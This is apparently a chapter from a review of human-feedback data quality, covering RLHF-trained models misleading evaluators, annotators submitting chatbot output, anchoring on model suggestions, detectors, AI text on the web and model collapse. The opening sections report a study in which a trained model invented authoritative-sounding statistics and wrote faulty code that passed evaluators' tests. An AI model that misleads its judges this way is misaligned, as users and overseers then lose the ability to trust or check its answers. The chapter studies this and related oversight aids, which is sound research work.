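ChatGPT's users could at least recognise flattery once they paid attention to it. When an answer is wrong in a way the judge can't detect, a developer may never hear a complaint. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes this worse. (Their paper came out before the work by Wen and a different team on training without human labels.)

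In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 people from the freelance site Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge whether it worked, which they could do by running it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after the training.

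For the story questions, the team trained the model against either a general reward model, based on preferences from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, or one specific to the task. For programming, the team rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Source of the training score | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
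|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model (stories) | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Task-specific reward model (stories) | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Two simplest tests (programming) | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. They tried as hard after training as before, using the full three minutes on the stories both times and writing slightly more tests for the newer programs.

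The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers. It invented statistics that sounded authoritative, and its arguments stayed consistent, whereas the earlier model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's, but it fooled the evaluator because it passed all of the evaluator's tests.

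Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, dispute that ordinary training caused this. They found that the code cut the stories so short during training that in about 87% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model received none of the story. When a model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, training can only make the model more persuasive.

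Training raised the newer Llama model's accuracy from 49% to 72% when they gave both models the full story and let the newer one reason before answering. When they went back to the shortened stories, the newer model learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as the score rose. They tested only the general reward model on the story task and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. The programming results are still open to question because the code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

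*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that many companies also have to shorten texts to save computing power. They withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

The reply is partly persuasive. A story of 5,000 tokens is about 3,750 words, which takes 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and the evaluators had three minutes. Project Lily's contractors could be in a similar position with a long technical answer. Even so, someone who skims a story has more information than a reward model that isn't given it, and the original paper presented its method as standard practice. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, so the experiment is good evidence of what happens when neither the model nor its scorer can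 check the facts, but weak evidence about training where they can.

Giving judges more time is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers to the story questions, so careful readers can judge them. The evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict in three minutes, and at that rate a 15-minute verdict would cost $15. For 100,000 verdicts, that is $1.5 million instead of $300,000. Experts may catch mistakes that other people miss, though the 71.4% agreement on research reports suggests that they won't settle every case. In Liu and colleagues' work on reward models, annotators helped far more when they could use search engines and language models.

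Another approach is to have an AI critic point out possible errors for a person to check. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024) found that such critics caught more bugs in code than contractors paid to review it, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms.

Debate adds a second critic, who argues for the other side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested it on the same collection of stories. Two models argued for opposite answers before a judge who hadn't read the story. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no arguments. Here, more persuasive models made the judges more accurate, presumably because each model had an opponent with a reason to expose its false claims, whereas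 the evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues heard only one side.

These aids may be less effective against errors that training has made hard to spot. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of these aids don't test subtle, misleading mistakes. They also tried an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity. The detector had identified deliberately planted flaws in another model's code almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on their own model's faulty programs.

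## How often do paid annotators hand in model output?

An annotator who can't tell which of two answers is correct can ask a chatbot. If they hand in its verdict as their own, the developer records a human judgement that no person made. This is contamination, meaning model output in data recorded as human. (Elsewhere the word can also mean test questions leaking into training data.)

The developer could have bought much the same label from a model for far less. The loss is greater when the developer relies on people to check a model. In the earlier example of correcting an AI judge, people preferred the new assistant in 62% of a sample and the judge preferred it in 71%, so the developer subtracted 9 points from the judge's overall result. If annotators had secretly copied the judge on a random 35% of that sample, the "human" figure would have been about 65%, and the developer would have subtracted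 only 6 points.

### Summaries from crowd workers

The best-known estimate comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023). They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rerun part of a 2019 study of how information gets lost as people retell it. They paid workers $1 to condense a medical abstract to about 100 words, a task they expected to take around four minutes.

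Ready-made detectors worked poorly on these texts. GPTZero caught only six of ten summaries that the team generated with ChatGPT. The team therefore trained its own classifier on 128 summaries that people wrote for the 2019 study, 320 that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions, and the original abstracts. In tests on abstracts that weren't in its training data, the classifier was right 97% of the time.

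The team then applied the classifier to 46 new summaries submitted by 44 workers and estimated that 33–46% came from a model. The lower figure counts the 15 summaries to which the classifier gave at least a 98% probability of being model output, and the higher figure counts the 21 to which it gave at least 50%. Because the sample was small, the margins of error stretch from 20% to 61%.

Keystroke logs gave some independent support for the classifier's results. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, although many had just copied phrases from the abstract. Of the 13 summaries that shared least with the abstract, the classifier labeled 10 as model-written, even at the stricter threshold. It labeled none of the five fully typed summaries as model-written, but five is too few to show that it rarely mislabels human writing.

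A few weeks later, the team and several new colleagues repeated the task with 161 workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, report that the classifier flagged 33.3% of these summaries. A raw count like this is slightly off because any classifier misses some model output and flags some human writing. For example, one that catches 90% of model-made texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones will flag about 32% of a batch in which the true share is 35%. If researchers know both error rates, they can work backwards:

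true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With the error rates of the team's own classifier, this correction gave an estimate of 35.4% (margin of error 28% to 43%). The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had pasted something and only 9% of the others. It had no information about pasting, so this difference is good evidence that it was detecting something real.

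Both studies date from mid-2023, and the researchers chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for ChatGPT. A third is therefore a reasonable estimate for short, dull writing tasks at that time. It is weak evidence about other tasks, or about workers now that many more people use AI.

### What prevention achieved

For the second half of the Prolific study, the team split 720 workers into nine groups. It told some workers nothing about AI, hinted that others should use their own words, and directly asked the rest not to use AI. Within each of these conditions, workers saw one of three versions of the page: a normal one, one that showed the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy it, or one that blocked copying and pasting.

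The estimated share of model-made summaries was 27.6% with no restrictions and 15.9% with a direct request and the image. Each group had only about 80 people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but across all the groups three of the four measures clearly reduced AI use. The hint about using their own words made almost no difference.

Asking workers afterwards whether they had used AI was not a reliable check. The team identified 31 people who had almost certainly used it, because they had finished impossibly fast or pasted in pieces of ChatGPT's web page. Only 11 admitted it.

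Ordinary quality checks wouldn't have caught the model-written summaries. Summaries that the classifier attributed to a model kept more of the abstracts' key terms than human ones did (40% against 31%), and workers who had received the direct request kept fewer. The model-written summaries were also much more alike. They might satisfy a developer who only wants good summaries, but not one who wants to know how different people would summarise a text.

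### What researchers have noticed

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen model-generated material in their data. This 44% is a share of researchers, not of answers, so someone who found one suspicious answer among a thousand counts the same as someone who found five hundred.

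The number could be too low, since some researchers may not have looked for model output or may have missed it. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had seen it. The number could also be too high, because researchers who had the problem had more reason to answer the survey. Most judged whether a text was model output by its style or by how quickly the worker finished, and only five had used an automatic detector.

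Of the 44 researchers who noticed the material, 57% excluded at least some of it, 27% kept some with a warning label, and 14% included some without special treatment. Since 38 of the 100 researchers had collected answers to train machine-learning models, some of this text has probably ended up in training data that is supposed to come from humans. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey about AI use.

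Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Zhang and others in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used a language model to answer open-ended questions. The 2026 review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* also puts reported use at almost a third for text-heavy crowd work, though it may draw on the same few studies.

Researchers agree less about how often AI agents complete whole surveys with no person involved. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) examined about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and flagged fewer than 1%, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* On Mechanical Turk the share was about 16%, apparently more because of crude scripts than chatbots. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, which outside researchers can't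 test. A rival paper, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Neither paper measures how often a real worker pastes in a chatbot's answer.

### Vetted experts

None of these studies tested the lawyers, doctors and programmers whom developers now hire through vendors. These experts risk more by handing in model output, because the vendor knows who they are and may be paying them hundreds of dollars an hour. But a model could also save them more work, since their tasks can take hours and often consist of writing, such as an ideal answer or a rubric.

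Hard tasks offer some protection against copied model output. Developers often want problems that their own model gets wrong, so an expert who copies that model's solution may hand in an error that a second expert will notice. But the expert could use a competitor's stronger model. A model may also write a plausible rubric for a problem it can't solve, and omissions in a rubric are harder to spot than a wrong answer.

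Most of the evidence about this group comes from journalists. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents, one of which indicates that the projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three said contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happens "all the time" and that "tons" have been caught among thousands.

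A contractor who admitted using AI showed Cox what they said was a termination letter, which referred to problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor. The company told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

Contractors who review other contractors' work also faced strict rules. One document bars them from using any AI to write feedback or comments, including translation tools and the writing assistant Grammarly. This is demanding for someone working in a second language, but Grammarly can do anything from fixing a comma to rewriting a whole paragraph, so a ban is easier to explain than a limit on how much correction is acceptable.

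Cox's reporting shows that some vetted contractors hand in model output and that vendors dismiss people for it. It doesn't give a rate, because "tons" among thousands could mean 1% or 20%, and contractors who hide their AI use well aren't counted.

Scale AI had a similar problem earlier, according to Futurism's summary of internal documents obtained by the business magazine Inc. Its "Bulba Experts" programme, which trained Google's AI systems, was supposed to employ authorities in the relevant fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes", and many of them still got paid. The episode suggests that some contributors lacked the expertise they were supposed to have. Futurism's summary doesn't specify how much of the spam came from a model.

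Banning AI doesn't guarantee careful judgement either, even if every label then comes from a human. A fourth contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they choose answers at random or deliberately pick the worst one to sabotage the training.

### Why annotators do it

Prolific workers who admitted using AI finished their summaries in 22% less time, which raises hourly earnings by about 28% when each task pays a fixed price. If the platform detected and refused to pay for 22% of their summaries, they would earn no more per hour than honest workers. At any lower rate of detection, using AI would still earn them more, unless they also risked losing their accounts.

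Contractors paid by the hour don't earn more by finishing early, but they may have a deadline. Fortune (2023) described Google contractors who assessed answers about medication doses and state laws without specific expertise, sometimes with three minutes per answer. A layperson can rarely research a dose in that time but could easily ask a chatbot.

Low pay can't be the whole explanation, since some assignments reportedly paid more than $50 an hour, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). The contractor with the termination letter told Cox that they "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Habit also matters, as Prolific workers who often used ChatGPT in daily life were about 19 percentage points more likely to use it for the task.

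Higher pay might reduce AI use by making the job more worth keeping, or increase it by attracting more people who want to do as many tasks as possible. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a registered experiment with about 4,000 people, varies base pay and tracks AI use through signs such as keystrokes, mouse movements and switches between browser tabs.

### When the developer supplies the suggestion

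Developers sometimes give annotators model output on purpose. A model fills in a label or drafts an answer, and a person confirms or corrects it. This isn't cheating, and AI tools can make annotators' labels more useful, as in Liu and colleagues' work. But people may accept suggestions they would never have thought of themselves.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared annotators who saw a model's suggestions with annotators who didn't. In the main experiment, annotators read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

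| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between majority labels and GPT-4's | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap when all five annotators had to agree | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The ranges cover three ways of showing the suggestions, including one that disclosed they came from AI. Annotators who saw suggestions didn't save any time, although they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident and thought they understood the task better.

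The majority found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with GPT-4's text suggestions. A health department reading the second set of results might conclude that statistics persuade far more people than they do.

GPT-4's text suggestions also made the model look much better. Its labels scored 0.47 on F1, a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, when compared with the labels of people working alone. The same labels scored 0.79 when compared with those of people who had seen its suggestions. Agreement among annotators, which developers use as a sign of reliability, also rises when everyone sees the same suggestion, whether or not it is right.

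Themes in a conversation are partly a matter of opinion, so some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been improvements. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with correct answers. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why.

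People caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits or similar slips, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission, while random guessing would have caught half. Most people apparently accepted figures that didn't look wrong, including those with conceptual errors. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it doesn't show how well the same people would have done without them.

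Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the others and accepted more wrong ones, as one would expect if people avoid extra work. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and overall accuracy was nearly the same (68% with the extra step, 66% without).

Neither a bonus for the most accurate 10% nor seeing three wrong figures at the start made a clear difference. Attitudes towards AI mattered more. Some participants had taken a survey about their views on AI a week earlier, and those with a less favourable view caught more errors and were more accurate overall. People who are enthusiastic about AI may be more likely to apply for jobs training it, so developers could end up with annotators who catch fewer errors.

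As a precaution, a developer can have annotators label a random part of the data before they see any of the model's suggestions. The developer can then measure how much the suggestions change people's labels, and test the model only on labels it didn't influence. Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing the model's confidence or several alternatives, which might make people less likely to accept a single answer.

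### Detecting model-written text

When AI use isn't allowed, the simplest defence is to ask people not to use it. In the Prolific experiment, a direct request reduced AI use, but not enough. Technical barriers help too, but they become outdated. Current chatbots can read text in an image, so showing the task as a picture no longer helps much. Blocking copying and pasting has a different drawback, which is that it removes one of the best clues that someone used AI.

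Platforms can monitor keystrokes and browser tabs, which catches careless cheats but not someone who asks a chatbot on their phone and types out the answer. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, writes that the platform's checks for automated behaviour were 100% accurate in internal testing. According to Retraction Watch, a Prolific tool identified all 125 AI-completed surveys and flagged none of 124 human ones. With only 124 human surveys, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%. Detecting an agent that fills in a whole survey is also a different task from detecting a person who copies an answer.

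Text detectors look for patterns of wording that are more common in model output. Even a good one leaves some contamination. Suppose 350 of 1,000 answers came from a model, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of human answers. It removes 315 of the model's answers and about 6 or 7 of the 650 human ones. Of the roughly 679 answers left, 35 came from a model:

35 / 679 ≈ 5%

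That is a big improvement on 35%, but real detectors may do much worse. If a detector caught 60% of model-written answers, as GPTZero did in the 2023 test, 18% of the remaining answers would be model-written. If it caught 26%, the figure Veselovsky and colleagues give for OpenAI's detector at the time, the share would be 29%. Newer detectors are still less accurate on paraphrased text and unfamiliar subjects, and text that a person and a model wrote together is even harder to classify.

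False alarms matter more when the penalty is dismissal. If 5% of 10,000 contractors cheat, a detector that catches 90% of cheaters and wrongly flags 1% of honest contractors will flag 450 cheaters and 95 honest people, so about one in six of those flagged is innocent. If only 1% cheat, it will flag more honest people than cheaters (99 versus 90).

This may be why the rules on OpenAI's projects forbid reviewers to use detectors, on the grounds that they are "not reliable". Reviewers instead look for an overall pattern of signs, such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. They aren't supposed to tell contractors what made them suspicious, because that would help cheats avoid detection, but this secrecy also makes it harder for honest contractors who use dashes to defend themselves. When contractors ask in Slack whether an example is AI, the answer is usually yes, according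 to one of Cox's sources, but nobody in the conversation can check it.

### Labels that contain no text

A text detector can't show whether an annotator used a model to make a preference comparison, because the record contains only the choice, which looks the same whether they read both answers carefully, asked ChatGPT or flipped a coin. Written justifications, like those in HelpSteer3-Preference, only partly solve this. A detector would flag an annotator who made their own choice but had a model write the explanation, and would miss one who copied a model's choice and wrote the explanation themselves.

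Checking whether annotators agree doesn't solve the problem either, because people who copy the same model agree with each other. A method that rates annotators by how closely they match their peers could therefore give copiers extra weight.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a better test in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. (This is a different Zhang from the one whose survey found 34% of people using AI.) The test is a form of peer prediction, which assesses people by comparing their answers with other people's when no one knows the right ones. This version looks for agreement between people that a model's label can't explain.

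The developer first has a model label the same comparisons and groups them by its answer. Within each group, the method calculates how often two annotators agree about the same comparison, and subtracts how often one's answer to that comparison matches the other's answer to a different one:

score = agreement on the same comparison − agreement across different comparisons

Suppose the model chose A for every comparison in a group, and A really is better in 70% of them. Careful annotators are independently right 84% of the time, the accuracy that the InstructGPT agreement rate implied earlier. They will choose A in about 64% of cases, which gives these scores:

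| Pair of annotators | Same comparison | Different comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful annotators | 73% | 54% | 0.19 |
| A careful annotator and a copier | 64% | 64% | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| A careful annotator and a random clicker | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The annotators who copy the model score zero even though they agree perfectly, because they would agree just as often on unrelated comparisons. The careful annotators score above zero because they notice the same model errors.

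Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 real preference comparisons. They replaced some annotators with simulated cheats, because no one knows who cheats in real data. The cheats copied GPT-4, clicked at random or almost always gave the most common answer. The method scored an original annotator above a cheat about 85% of the time. The older methods tested did so 65–70% of the time, and did worse than chance in the worst tenth of simulated crowds.

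That is accurate enough to warn a developer about a batch of data, but not to justify dismissing an annotator. The team also treated all the original annotators as honest, though some probably weren't.

The method works best when the developer correctly guesses which model the cheats are using. When the developer's labels came from a different model, copied labels often still agreed with people's answers more than the method could account for. The method also assumes that cheats make fairly little effort. Someone who reads both answers and combines their own view with the model's can be much harder to detect, and an honest annotator with unusual tastes may score as badly as a cheat.

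Better models will make the test weaker. If the model in the example were right 95% of the time instead of 70%, two careful annotators would score only 0.04, because they would have few chances to agree with each other against it. Copying would then do less harm on questions with a right answer, but it would still do harm where a developer wants to learn how people's tastes differ, because everyone who copies the model reports the same taste.

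## What happens when model output fills the public text that models learn from?

Annotators who paste in a chatbot's answer are usually breaking a contract, but most people who publish model output on the web have made no such promise, and crawlers collect their pages along with everyone else's. Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl's archive, going back to 2019. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

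### AI text on the web

Visokay and colleagues used two detectors. Open Pangram learned from labelled examples of human and AI writing, while Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to language models. To measure the false alarm rate, the team ran the detectors on pages archived before 2022, when models had written very little of the web. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. It caught about 72% of known model-written texts in English but only 36% of those in other languages.

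The team corrected for both kinds of error, much as the Prolific study did for its count of model-written summaries, but used separate error rates for different kinds of page. The true share may be higher than 24%, because the correction assumes that the two detectors miss different texts, when they tend to miss the same ones.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, with 10% of English pages flagged in July 2026, whereas Visokay and colleagues estimate 33% for pages only in English a month later. Both teams used Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages, but the 10% is the raw share that the detector flagged. If it caught 72% of AI text and wrongly flagged 1% of human text, the true share would be about 13%, still far below 33%. For the true share to be 33%, the detector would have to miss more than 70% of pages with AI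 text. That could happen if one team's settings counted light editing and the other's mostly didn't, since the share of the web that is "AI text" depends heavily on how much help from a model counts.

Recently published pages contain more AI text than the web as a whole. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled new English-language sites and tested the longest paragraph from each. By mid-2025, 35% were classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted. In a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater and colleagues flagged over a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but they could find a date on only 10–15% of pages.

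In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite estimates that AI writes half of new English articles, and that this share has barely changed since early 2025. The three detectors it used each had an average error rate below 2%, but Graphite didn't test them on AI drafts that people had edited. AI's share of all web pages can still rise while its share of new articles stays steady, because many existing pages predate ChatGPT.

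The amount of AI text in a training set also depends on which sites a developer collects. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of .com pages contain AI text, compared with about 6% of .gov and .edu pages. They also ranked sites by how many important sites link to them. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites, such as the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least connected, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville.

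### AI text in research papers

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) reports signs of model-assisted writing in 89% of open-access biomedical papers from December 2025. For abstracts alone, the share was 68%. One edited paragraph can be enough for a paper to count, so the 89% figure is not the share of text that models wrote.

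Instead of classifying each paper, Holzwarth and colleagues tracked 379 words that models use unusually often. They projected each word's trend from 2018–2022 forward to estimate how often it would have appeared without models. "These", for example, should have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025 but appeared in 50%. The 17 extra points must come from the 67% of abstracts that otherwise wouldn't have contained the word. Even if a model added "these" to every abstract it edited, it must have edited at least a quarter of them:

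minimum share edited = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = 0.17 / 0.67 ≈ 25%

Counting a single word gives a low minimum for the share of abstracts edited by models, because models often edit an abstract without adding that word. Counting abstracts that contain any word from a larger set raises the minimum. When nearly every edited abstract contains at least one of the words, the minimum is close to the true share. In simulations, the method came within two percentage points of the true share.

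Earlier estimates were lower, partly because some methods gave only a loose minimum. Gray (2025) found in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* that models had probably helped with more than 10% of papers in all fields in 2024. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) found that model use grew fastest in computer science and slowest in mathematics and the Nature journals.

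The 89% depends on the assumption that scientists' own vocabulary would have followed its old trend. If they have picked up words from chatbots, the method will count some of their unaided writing as a model's.

### Models' influence on people's language

Unscripted speech is a good place to look for this influence because speakers can't paste in a chatbot's words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 737,083 hours of spontaneous podcast conversation for *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since revised). They compared each word ChatGPT favours with a blend of other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above its comparison blend 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

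Yakura and colleagues showed how this might happen in an experiment with 496 people. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Three minutes later, they described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The researchers assigned the words at random, so people's existing habits can't explain the difference. But the effect may not last, since the test came only three minutes after the game.

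"Delve" itself fell below its expected level in several kinds of podcast after mid-2024, perhaps because people had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI or because newer models used it less. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), another study of unscripted speech, found only moderate and selective changes and no significant increase in "delve". It suggests that models may amplify words that were already becoming popular. It also found a much sharper rise in writing than in speech, so most of the change in research papers probably comes from people using models, as Holzwarth and colleagues assume.

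Human feedback may be why models overuse words such as "delve". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, reports that neither training data nor model architecture explains the overuse. The pattern is consistent with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and a later study of a Llama model supports that explanation more directly. If that explanation is right, the choices of a fairly small group of annotators have changed how podcast hosts talk.

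Models' influence on how people write complicates the idea of fresh human data. A columnist who writes every word may still have learned some phrases from a chatbot, and the column would then be less independent of models than one from 2015. Styles converge more strongly when people write with a model. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that their texts tend to become alike in style even when they use different companies' models.

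### Model collapse

When each new model learns from the previous model's output, small errors can build up until the models lose much of the variety and accuracy of the original data. This is called model collapse. A model that learns only people's heights provides a simple example.

The model receives 100 heights, fits a bell curve to them, and generates 100 new heights from the curve. The next model fits a curve to those, and so on. Each curve has a mean and a variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean and measures how spread out the heights are. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the curve that makes the data as probable as possible, gives:

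fitted variance = sum of (each height − average of the 100 heights)² / 100

This tends to be slightly too small, because the average of any 100 heights fits those particular heights at least as well as the true mean does. With n heights, the expected result is:

expected fitted variance = (1 − 1/n) × previous variance

For 100 heights, the expected variance falls by 1% a round. After 100 rounds, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. Unusual heights become much rarer. If 1 in 44 people in the original population exceed a certain height, only about 1 in 2,000 would exceed it on a curve with the same mean and 37% of the variance. A typical run keeps only about 13% of the variance, because a few runs that keep much more pull up the average.

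Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the expected variance, but it doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. Random changes multiply from round to round, so the losses outweigh the gains. For example, a 50% fall followed by a 50% rise leaves 75% of the starting variance.

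More data slows the process. With a million heights per round, 100 rounds would reduce the expected variance by only about 0.01%. Language is harder to preserve because it includes so many rare things. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain village, and a model that has learned exactly that frequency generates a million documents. There is still a 37% chance that none of them mentions the village, in which case a later model trained only on those documents can't recover it.

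Shumailov and colleagues also tested Meta's OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on a standard collection of text, had it continue every passage, and trained the next model on the continuations. Later models were worse at predicting the original text. They produced more text that the first model would have given a high probability, along with some strange passages it would never have written. Given a prompt about medieval church builders, the fifth-generation model produced text about something translated into more than 100 languages.

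When the team mixed in a random 10% of the original data each round, performance fell only slightly. The serious losses therefore depend on each model learning almost entirely from the previous model's output. The way the team generated text may also have contributed to the losses. The team searched for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, and another team later found that less random output made errors grow faster.

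### Keeping the original data

Old web pages don't disappear when new ones go up. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data each round with adding new output to everything collected so far. They analysed linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Write E for the first model's error, beyond the noise no model can predict. After n rounds, the expected error is:

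replacing the data: E × n

adding to the data: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In round 10, the new data make up a tenth of the total, so their noise shifts the result a tenth as much as it would if they were the only data, and adds a hundredth as much squared error.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered throwing out the old data but generating a larger synthetic set each round, so that the amount of data still grows. This slows the growth in error but doesn't stop it:

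| Rounds | Data replaced | Replaced by a growing synthetic set | New data added to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × E | 1 × E | 1 × E |
| 10 | 10 × E | 2.9 × E | 1.55 × E |
| 100 | 100 × E | 5.2 × E | 1.63 × E |

Experiments with language models of up to 125 million parameters gave similar results. Performance got worse when the team replaced the original data with model output, and stayed the same or improved when the team added model output to the original data. However, the "original" data were simple children's stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the models had fewer rare facts and styles to lose than they would with human text. In a test with pictures of faces, error rose slowly even when the original data stayed in the training set, and details such as glasses disappeared.

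The reassuring result requires the developer to keep the original data and train on the whole growing collection. By round 100, the original data make up only 1% of that collection, and a developer who can train on only a small sample may miss much of the rare material. Even though the error is bounded, it can end up 64% higher than at the start.

The result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues is compatible with a theorem about "strong" collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further as its training set grows. That proof is about whether more data keeps reducing error, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error keeps rising over many rounds. If a fixed share of the data has the same fault, adding more of the same mixture won't average the fault away, but the error needn't increase either.

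### Adding synthetic text on purpose

Developers also add model output to pretraining deliberately, often with good results. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. They had a model rewrite web pages more clearly or as questions and answers. At larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy at predicting human text 5–10 times faster than models trained on web text alone.

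Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text. Training only on textbook-style passages that a model wrote from outlines gave notably worse results, and mixtures containing them showed some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict. The web text in the comparison was unfiltered, so some of the speed-up could come from cleaning up bad pages, which a good filter might also do. Larger models tolerated high shares of synthetic text less well, so the best mixture for a leading model could contain less of it.

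*It's All Training* (2026) describes how the French company Pleias went further and trained small models entirely on synthetic text. The models learned from almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers, which other models had written mainly from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. With the same amount of computing, a version with 600 million parameters beat identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs by 11–17 points, even after those models had some post-training.

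When Pleias prompted a single large model with rotating instructions, the questions came out too similar, so it trained a model to write questions that met randomly chosen specifications, such as a difficulty, a style and a type of user. The team also made 20% of the questions call for a correction, a refusal or a cautious answer, so that models trained on them wouldn't learn to answer everything confidently. The models still lagged on tests of broad web knowledge, which a limited set of articles can't supply.

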